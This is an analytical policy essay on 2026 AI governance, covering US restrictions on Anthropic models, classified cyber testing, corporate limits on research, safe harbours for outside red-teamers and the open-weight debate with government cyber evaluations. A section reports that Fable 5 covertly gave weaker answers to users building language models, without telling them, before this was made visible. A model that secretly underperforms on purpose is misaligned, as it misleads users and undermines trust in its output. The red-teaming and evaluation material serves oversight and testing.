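The 2025 rule was better drafted, and it had a firmer legal basis because weights are something a person can send. It would have made weights harder to steal or divert, but it would have done nothing to stop a customer from getting around the safeguards of a model running in the United States. In June 2026 the US government had no rule for either danger, and it would have needed two separate rules to address both.

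### The effect on defenders

On 14 June, more than a hundred security and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration in a letter to lift the restrictions. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), they complained that the administration had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it. Nearly 150 people eventually signed the letter.

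Their argument depends on defenders and attackers writing the same sort of program. When specialists find a flaw, they often write a short program that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real and to check that the repair works. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the letter, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* that the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's findings, thought any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic's new filter blocks more harmless requests, which suggests she was at least partly right.

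Earlier in June, Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, many of which were searching their own systems for weaknesses. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that they had limited time to find these weaknesses before attackers learned to use such models well. She also noted that security teams employ many foreigners, so a rule based on nationality could divide a team in the middle of its work. Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, was more open to restriction. He did not think it was necessarily right in June but thought it might be once models could do more serious harm.

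Critics of the order argued that other models could do everything Amazon had reported, so the restriction prevented nothing. They also argued that defenders had lost something irreplaceable. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because if other models could do the same work, defenders could have used them instead. Both can be true only if Mythos 5 is much better than its rivals at other security tasks, which is also the best reason to worry about who uses it. Nobody has published an estimate of how many repairs the 18-day restriction delayed or how many attacks it prevented.

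### The case for acting before the proof

A government can restrict a model because of its marginal risk, or simply because it has a dangerous capability. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, thinks critics dismiss the second approach too easily. A capability that has spread cannot be called back, so a government that waits for proof of marginal risk may get it too late. The second approach is also easier to apply, because officials do not need to know what every other model can do. Hoefer sees this ease as a danger too, since nearly every leading model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, and the government may restrict far too much because it is convenient. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the lawyer's version of the case for speed, which is to stop the export first and settle the technical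 argument afterwards.

This is a reasonable way to treat a hosted model for a few days. The company can switch the model off or back on in an afternoon, so if the pause is a mistake, customers lose some work and are inconvenienced. If the suspicion is right, the pause prevents irreversible harm. But the argument gets weaker every day, because officials have had more time to examine the evidence and the disruption keeps growing. An order based on it ought to expire after a week or two unless the government can show an independent reviewer why it should continue. Lutnick's order had no expiry date and no reviewer, and it ended when he was satisfied.

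There was some reason to fear Mythos 5, the model behind the worst of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed later that summer. But a rule about who may use a model does little to change how a laboratory contains it.

### Classified tests and the GPT-5.6 request

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed a much gentler policy. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. A model above a certain threshold would become a "covered frontier model". Its developer could voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order stated that nothing in the section on this process authorised compulsory licensing of new models.

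Lutnick then imposed one on a single company. He did not strictly break the order, because he relied on export law and the disclaimer covers only the order's section on frontier models. But it became harder for other developers to regard cooperation as voluntary.

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, but he agreed, and GPT-5.6 went to a short list of partners on 26 June. No law required him to do so, but Anthropic's best models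 were still restricted when the request came, and he could see what might happen if he refused.

The order of 2 June also affects what researchers can learn about these models. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the director of the NSA makes "such a determination". Senator Ted Budd takes this to mean that the director decides when to share the results, but it may mean only that the director decides which models cross the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and that the scheme could miss important models if their developers decline to take part.

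Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials on 26 June, after reports that the administration had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, to stop publishing its findings. He supported a role for the NSA but asked that the centre be allowed to publish its research as far as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). His best example was that the centre had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products by publishing its work on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

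It makes sense to classify some results, because a detailed account of what a model can attack would also help attackers. But a comparison of several models on the flaws in Amazon's report would have shown whether Lutnick or Anthropic was right about the marginal risk, and it need not have revealed how to exploit those flaws. The centre did test Fable 5's old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong, but the public knows this only because Anthropic announced it.

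## Company limits on AI research and publication

Three days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic placed its own limits on what researchers could do with Fable 5. Companies run most of the leading AI laboratories and own the models that many other scientists use, so they can restrict research without government help. A researcher who objects has few legal remedies, because the First Amendment restricts the government but not Anthropic.

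### Fable 5's hidden limits

With Fable 5, Anthropic published a 319-page system card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests. One paragraph disclosed that the model would give deliberately weaker help to people who seemed to be developing leading language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the original wording. Anthropic's examples of such development were building the software for a model's main training run, linking many computers to train one model, and designing AI chips. Anthropic could weaken an answer by altering the user's request, adjusting the model's internal signals, or adding a small set of specially trained weights, and it would not tell the user.

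Fable 5 also had limits on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, but those were visible. When one applied, the user saw a notice, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

Researchers objected within hours. Ready, who trains small models for a travel app, pointed out that a programmer who got a bad answer could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden rule had taken effect. For a scientist this is worse than a refusal, because instead of trying another model they may drop a good idea or publish a wrong result. The system card lists undermining research at other AI developers among the ways a misaligned model could do harm, and a user would have had trouble telling such sabotage from the safeguard working as intended.

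Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The effect on individual users would vary widely, because most never ask how to train a large model and a few ask often. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI chips, said Fable 5 was degrading its work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026). Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly.

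On 10 June Anthropic apologised and announced that it would make the limit visible.

| | Original version, 9 June | Revised version, June | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work restricted | Developing leading language models | The same | The same; the listed examples now include low-level code for certain non-standard chips |
| Who answers in the app | Fable 5, with its help weakened | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
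| What the user learns | Nothing | A notice in the app, or a reason for the refusal if a program sent the request | The same |

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding the limit. People can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so it has to be robust, and building it takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. Anthropic therefore warned users to expect more false alarms once the limit was visible. Most researchers would probably accept that, since they can dispute a block they know about. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

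Anthropic still blocks some requests for language-model development, and this can cost researchers money. According to its article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company charges for these requests, and for some others, even when it blocks them before the model has written anything. Anthropic says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards and that false alarms are rarest in the categories where it charges. Users still pay if the filter blocks one of these requests by mistake. The filter also reads attached files and search results, so it may react to text the user didn't write.

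### Safety and competition at Anthropic

Anthropic gave a commercial reason, a safety reason and a national security reason for limiting help with language models. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds a concern about speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards, although the company was "uncertain about the severity" of this risk. A spokesperson quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026) also wanted to protect the United States and its allies' lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them. Competition was evidently part of the original motive, since a heading in the revised system card still calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards".

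Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, suggested a way to tell the motives apart. If a company mainly fears that AI is advancing too fast, it should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it, because laboratories that are behind can catch up without advancing the frontier. Anthropic did the opposite, and its staff had used Mythos 5 extensively before the release. The company could coherently answer that it trusts its own safeguards more than its rivals', but every laboratory can say the same about itself.

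There was also little evidence of danger. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 performed well below the company's human engineers at AI research, and Anthropic saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. METR's outside testing was consistent with this. The model might still help a weaker laboratory a good deal with specialised engineering, but the system card gives no estimate of how much.

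*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the motives were probably mixed, considers both legitimate, and objects only to the secrecy. That seems fair, since a company has no general duty to help its competitors. But a company that cites safety for a decision it would have made anyway for profit will find it harder to persuade people when the danger is real.

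The limits on biology look more like a safety measure, because they turn away drug companies that would pay for the model and give Anthropic no obvious advantage over its rivals. Fable 5 passes many questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to an older model, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research". These limits restrict far more science than the rule that caused the outcry.

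The evidence was also better. In one exercise, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and asked the teams to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist produced better plans than any of the three teams with one. The exercise had only six teams and tested planning rather than laboratory work, but it did measure the ability that worried the company. Anthropic plans to give vetted biologists fuller access.

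### Papers and employees at DeepMind and Meta

A company can also restrict research by stopping its own scientists from publishing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Those interviewed said the company wanted to protect its lead in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

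ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes DeepMind's new publication rules. Managers delayed some papers for up to six months and blocked others, including papers that contained sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main AI model, or made it look worse than its competitors. They reportedly also blocked some papers about weaknesses in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming hostile. DeepMind acknowledged that the policy had changed but said it still shared a lot of research with academics.

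These motives are almost entirely commercial, though the effects on science vary. Delaying publication of a new method by six months is an ordinary way to protect an investment, and other researchers eventually get the method. Blocking unflattering comparisons does more harm, because readers who see only the favourable results will overrate the model. Keeping quiet about another company's weaknesses could make people less safe, unless DeepMind warns that company privately.

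One DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company publishing "the Transformer paper" today, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. In that 2017 paper, Google researchers described the design on which nearly all large language models are based, including OpenAI's. Publishing it greatly helped both the field and Google's competitors, which has probably made Google's managers more cautious about publishing.

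Scientists have some power to resist such limits, because their careers depend on published work and other employers want them. ITdaily reports that some left DeepMind because of the rules. Yann LeCun's departure from Meta may be a similar case. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, a report on his talk at a Paris technology conference, lists "talk of restricting publications" among his reasons, along with pressure on Meta's long-term research laboratory to serve short-term goals. The phrase is the reporter's and describes a discussion, not a rule. LeCun now runs a company that competes with Meta for researchers, though he insisted he was not bitter.

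LeCun says Meta's executives argued every week about whether to release the weights of the language model Llama 2, until Mark Zuckerberg decided to release them. Researchers around the world benefited, but Meta's earlier openness depended on its chief executive and could end if he changed his mind.

Some contracts restrict what employees may say as well as what they may publish. In November 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that DeepMind staff in London were protesting against non-disparagement agreements that many had signed as a condition of employment. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens joined a discussion about the agreements. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new ones, but the older agreements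 remain in dispute. One employee thought the clause was meant to intimidate people even if no court would enforce it. Joseph Meyer's 1977 letter to the engineers' institute that published Hellman's papers intimidated cryptographers in this way, because nobody could be sure what the export rules covered.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The three denied wrongdoing in an open letter a week later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes their concern that the company's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

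OpenAI replied the next day, saying that an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company did not identify the policies or the information.

Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

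Both accounts could be partly true. Researchers can break a confidentiality rule in good faith, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against people whose work is inconvenient. OpenAI has secrets worth protecting, since details of its security would help anyone trying to steal a model. But an outside investigator depends on employees being willing to talk, and they will share less if they don't know what they are allowed to share. An independent reviewer who could read the messages might establish whether the three broke a rule, without making anything sensitive public.

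California's SB 53 would probably not have protected employees for talking to METR, a private nonprofit, because it covers reports to the authorities or within the company.

### Safe harbours for outside testers

To find out whether a model will help with something harmful, a tester outside the company has to ask it to, which usually breaks the company's terms of service. The company's automated systems may then suspend the tester's account because the requests look just like misuse, and the company might also sue. The artist Reid Southen lost his account with the image generator Midjourney after showing that it would produce images very close to scenes from well-known films.

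In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to people who test models in good faith. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them if they follow accepted rules for disclosing their findings. The technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts. Since a company cannot easily tell who is acting in good faith, universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, and anyone who lost an account could appeal to an independent reviewer.

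Several companies already had policies protecting people who looked for conventional security flaws, but these often did not cover tests for bias or dangerous advice. Some also reserved the sole right to decide what counted as good faith, which left little protection for researchers whose results embarrassed the company.

The fullest version so far is in the EU's 2025 code of practice for the most capable models. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to their models and not to take legal or technical action against them for testing or publishing. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 working days. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI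 signed the code, and Meta refused.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding security flaws, published a standard safe harbour that any company can adopt. A company that adopts it treats good-faith AI testing as authorised and agrees not to sue over it, but only for systems the company owns or controls. US law has changed less. In October 2024 the Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt AI testers from the ban on bypassing digital locks, because it thought the obstacles they described mostly had causes other than the ban.

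These protections have large gaps. A company's promise cannot stop a prosecutor or a third party from taking action. Under the EU code, companies choose which evaluators to admit, although they must publish their criteria. A safe harbour for METR also does not protect an employee who talks to METR, so in the OpenAI dispute it would have protected only the evaluator.

A company could honour a safe harbour and still screen for misuse. It could require testers to register their names and projects, use separate accounts and let it keep records of their work. It could keep blocking individual answers without closing a tester's account. For the most dangerous subjects, testers could use a harmless substitute to show that a safeguard fails, without obtaining real instructions for a weapon. The company could still suspend someone on evidence of actual harm, if an independent reviewer heard the appeal.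 Anthropic already checks cybersecurity professionals who want some of its limits on Opus models relaxed, so vetting is practical. But Anthropic decides whom to accept, and a researcher who plans to criticise the company may reasonably hesitate to apply.

### Extending a priority rule to companies

A priority rule that bound only governments would have covered Lutnick's June 2026 letter but not the hidden limits in Fable 5, although both restricted what researchers could do with the same model in the same week. It also would not cover DeepMind's delays or OpenAI's dismissals. Even the EU's proposed *ERA Act* would let agreements with funders limit when and how scientists publish.

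Such a rule could also leave companies with more control over research. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that company safeguards and government export controls together concentrate power over AI in a few firms and agencies. It accepts that temporarily restricting Mythos may have been right, but warns that less well-meaning companies could use the precedent to control what answers people get. A law that removed the government's share of this power would leave the companies' share in place.

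There are good reasons to treat company limits differently from government limits. A government can send people to prison, and its orders apply to every laboratory in the country. A scientist whom Anthropic refuses can try OpenAI or download an open-weight model, and a DeepMind researcher who dislikes the company's rules can resign. Companies also have rights, and an American law that forced them to publish their research might violate the First Amendment. These arguments are strongest when several companies offer models of similar quality, and they weaken if one company moves far ahead or all of them adopt the same restriction.

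A general duty to publish would be expensive. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory spends $10 million on a better training method, which then earns it $2 million a month until competitors learn of it. If the laboratory keeps the method secret for six months, it earns $12 million and recovers its costs. If it must publish after three months, it earns $6 million and loses $4 million, so it may not do the research at all. The loss would be smaller if every laboratory had to publish, because each would receive the others' discoveries. But a company could avoid much of the duty by writing less down, and foreign competitors might use the results without publishing their own.

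A duty to publish everything could be dangerous, because it would cover a model's discoveries about how to break into computers. Legislators would need to make an exception for harmful results, and companies would then have an incentive to describe commercially valuable results as harmful. Officials would have to review those claims and decide which papers scientists may withhold.

A duty to give outsiders access would cost less, because a company could keep its weights and methods private. It would still have to pay for computing and for staff to vet applicants, and each additional user of a model without safeguards adds another opportunity for theft or misuse. Limiting the duty to companies with large revenues, as SB 53 does with most of its requirements, would spare small developers the expense.

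Narrower duties would deal with the worst of these cases with few drawbacks. Legislators could require a company to tell users when it deliberately weakens an answer, which Anthropic agreed to do within two days. They could also forbid companies to suppress evidence that a product is dangerous, and set a maximum delay for publishing it. Under the EU code, Google can normally delay an outside evaluator's findings by about six weeks, whereas DeepMind's scientists reported waiting as long as six months to publish theirs.

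## The 2026 dispute over open-weight models

Anthropic can weaken or block Fable 5's answers because the model runs on computers that Anthropic controls, but nobody has that control over a model people have downloaded. In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model came close to matching the best American models, and officials in Washington began to consider action against such models.

Moonshot, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (writing the parts of websites and apps that users see). In a broader ranking of text models, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40 per cent less. American policymakers had taken comfort from estimates that China was six to 12 months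 behind.

The reaction took about a week. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", meaning that it had trained its model on the answers of American models. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that sanctions and "Entity List designations" were possible (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). The Entity List names foreign organisations to which American companies may not sell controlled goods without a licence. Some officials were reportedly also considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

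Distillation probably does not explain K3's performance. Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, did not think it could. Techdirt (2026), a technology policy blog, adds that Moonshot had little time to copy Fable 5, which had been open to the public for less than three weeks in total when K3 appeared. Moonshot may have copied older models. If it broke a law or a contract, that would be a reason to punish Moonshot, but it would not make K3 more dangerous than a model trained honestly.

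### The industry letter

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies responded with an open letter dated 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI and Google joined a few days later, and Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The letter presents open weights as a matter of American competitiveness but, as Shepard (2026) noticed, mentions neither China nor Moonshot.

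The signatories first argue that open weights widen access. A start-up or university can build on a published model without paying to train one, and a company can use a small, cheap model for routine work and save the most capable models for hard problems. This is a good argument for small models but a weaker one for K3, which needs so many specialised chips that most organisations would have to rent it from a cloud company.

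They also expect open weights to increase competition among AI developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud computing and applications. K3's low price supports this. Customers would also gain control, because an organisation that runs its own copy of a model keeps its data to itself and can keep using the model if the supplier withdraws it. In June, for example, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks.

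The claims about security are more contentious. The signatories admit that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them gives a country single points of failure. Many people can examine an open model, they say, and can find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software.

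The attack on Hugging Face earlier that month supports some of this. The attackers were closed models. Hugging Face investigated using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and said the model let it do in hours an analysis that usually takes days. However, a closed model could have done the same work if its developer had vetted Hugging Face in advance, so the episode is stronger evidence that defenders need access to capable models than that everyone should have the weights.

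The signatories asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They defended distillation as an ordinary technique and wanted narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He admitted that a rule against American businesses using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition. But he argued that it would do nothing about people who want to cause harm, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

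His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Open weights hardly matter here, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. He also worries that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that powerful models may have serious alignment problems. Open weights can increase these risks because it is very difficult to put guardrails on a downloaded model or to monitor its use.

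Amodei wants the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling. China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so he thinks it cannot build better models than America's without American chips. He also wants action against industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He spoke favourably of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

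Such testing would have to be global to be effective, and Amodei thought China might agree to some of it because biological weapons threaten China too. China's agreement is the most uncertain part of his plan. If China refuses, American tests could keep an American company from publishing a dangerous model while Moonshot published a similar one.

Amodei agreed with the letter about access and customer control, and about competition "at least for some use cases". On security, he disputed its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He did not answer its point about single points of failure, which is awkward because his company sells only closed models.

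### Disputed facts and the burden of proof

The two sides may disagree about attackers and defenders partly because they have different attacks in mind. The letter's examples come from computer security, where a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and repair it. Amodei's example is biology, where he thinks defence would take years even in the best case. The signatories could be right about software and Amodei about biological attacks, in which case the same policy would not suit both kinds of attack.

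They could both be right about safeguards too. Open weights help people invent safeguards, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on access to weights for some of its safety research. But a developer that releases a model's weights can't make anyone keep the safeguards.

More evidence could at least partly settle these questions, but not the question of who should have to produce it. The dri.es blog post *Responsibility follows control*, which favours open weights, similarly describes the disagreement as being about when the risks justify restricting a release. The letter's signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which would let a developer publish until somebody demonstrates a harm. This is close to a priority rule. Under Amodei's proposal, the developer of a very capable model would have to wait for the test results.

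The signatories' rule works badly for the first model that turns out to be very dangerous, because nobody can recall its weights once the harm is clear. Amodei says that testing should determine whether an open model is riskier, but he does not say what should happen if the results are inconclusive, as they were in the largest laboratory trial of AI help for novices in biology. A duty to test would produce some evidence, but legislators would still have to decide how much evidence it takes to block a release, and whether to side with the developer or the government in doubtful cases.

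### Techdirt's charge

Techdirt thinks Amodei's opposition to a ban is empty. It summarises his position as a plan to "ban all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible". Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models, and Amodei would deny them chips and stop them from learning from American models. He would also require tests that, in Techdirt's view, could become expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can afford.

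Techdirt accepts that chip controls predate this dispute and are not aimed at open models. Its sharpest criticism is that, if Amodei trusts testing, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors, because a test will catch a dangerous capability however the model acquired it.

This does not address Amodei's main fear. The Chinese army will not submit a secret model to an American test, but limits on distillation might slow the model's development. But his own account makes the benefit look small, because he says distillation can bring China to within a few months of the United States but not level with it. He does not estimate how much further behind China would be without distillation.

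The charge about testing is partly right, because the same test would be harder for an open model to pass than for an equally capable closed one. The closed model's developer can point to its filters, monitoring and power to ban users, while an open model has to be acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards. Amodei's proposal could therefore amount to a ban on the most dangerous open models. But it would leave most others alone, so calling it a general ban on open weights is an exaggeration unless officials set the threshold very low.

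Each side has money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, has never released an open-weight one, and would gain if K3 disappeared. Shepard points out that wider adoption of open models could increase Nvidia's chip sales, and stricter chip controls would reduce them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computers many customers would use to run open models, and most of the smaller signatories buy AI or build on it, so they benefit from lower prices.

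OpenAI's signature is hard to interpret. Two days before the letter's date, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as allies on the issue. OpenAI told Axios that it saw open source as part of "democratizing access" within a national framework that it did not explain. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that after Anthropic declined to sign, critics including David Sacks accused it of using safety to defend its business. OpenAI and Google avoided that accusation by signing, and that may have been enough reason to sign.

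### How far open models trail

AISI has the best public measurements of how dangerous open models are compared with closed ones, at least for computer attacks. In July it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares each open model with the closed models that performed about as well and counts the months between their releases.

The institute used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or taking software apart to see how it works. Some suited someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, and others would challenge an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The other was the cyber range, a simulated network that the model had to attack from beginning to end without help. One range, called "The Last Ones", had 32 steps across about 20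 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the range, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

| Open-weight models | Distance behind leading closed models | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Several from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months on computer attacks | AISI |
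| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months across many abilities | CAISI, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months on short cyber tasks, more than 7 on the range | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short cyber tasks, nearly 7 on the range | AISI |

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with AISI to test K3 before Moonshot published the weights. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 was much better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models. On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

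The testers also asked K3 to write working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, because it earned credit for partial progress. But it never achieved the most serious result, which was to run commands of its own choosing on the target. The best models did this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

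K3 was therefore near the frontier in general rankings but much further behind at hacking. Policymakers who relied on the rankings that alarmed Washington would have overestimated the danger of K3 being used for hacking, and they could underestimate that danger for another model.

Measuring the lag in months can also mislead, because closed models do not improve at a steady rate. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. An open model four months behind in July only matched closed models from before those jumps. If the lag stayed between four and seven months, open models would catch up with April's closed models between August and November. AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict whether this would happen.

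AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. Attackers may then be able to afford to use them heavily. A long run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The open models' own safeguards gave little protection. DeepSeek's model refused a few tasks but complied when the testers asked again, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

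### The marginal-risk test

A lag in months does not measure how much harm a release would add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing this. The table applies them to K3, using the results of the AISI and CAISI tests.

| Step | K3 and attacks on company networks |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A criminal who already has a way into a small company's network uses K3 to take it over |
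| Assess the existing risk | Skilled hackers can do this already, and anyone can download GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 |
| Assess the existing defences | Software updates, monitoring, and staff who respond to alerts |
| Look for evidence of added risk | K3 reached step 17 on average and completed one attack in ten |
| Ask how easily people can defend against the addition | Defenders can use K3 as well, but poorly defended companies are the least likely to |
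| State the uncertainties | The simulated network had no active defenders, and attackers might improve K3 by further training |

On this evidence, K3 made attacks on weakly defended networks somewhat easier. That marginal risk is real, but it is probably not enough to justify a ban under a priority rule.

The right comparison for K3 at the second step is with what a criminal can use freely, which in July was mainly GLM-5.2 and other open models. The best closed models are better than K3, but that doesn't mean K3 adds nothing. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards off, whereas a criminal who uses the public versions has to get past filters and may lose the account.

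Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that most existing studies of misuse had skipped some of the steps and so could not establish the marginal risk. In two worked examples, they judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws but considerable risk from fake sexual images of real people. The judgment about software flaws was reasonable for the models of that time but is now out of date.

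The test has a weakness when developers release models in quick succession. Suppose each new open model gets six steps further on the range than the last. Three releases would take open models from GLM-5.2's step 11 to step 29, level with the best American models of July. Each release would look like a modest addition to what people already had, so a regulator who considered them one at a time might never object. Regulators could partly avoid this by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date, such as a year earlier.

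The US government adopted much of this reasoning in July 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had spent months studying the subject and considered three options, according to the law professor Farahany's online course: restricting open weights, monitoring them and preparing to act, or accepting and promoting them. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the NTIA's report, recommended monitoring. The agency thought the evidence did not yet justify restrictions but did not rule them out for later models. Officials were to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and act if a model crossed one.

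AISI and CAISI now do the first part of this well. They tested K3 within a week of its launch and published the results before the weights came out. But they did not specify a score at which the government should act, so developers cannot tell how close K3 came to being restricted, and a minister could cite the same results to justify either banning K3 or ignoring it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro as a middle course

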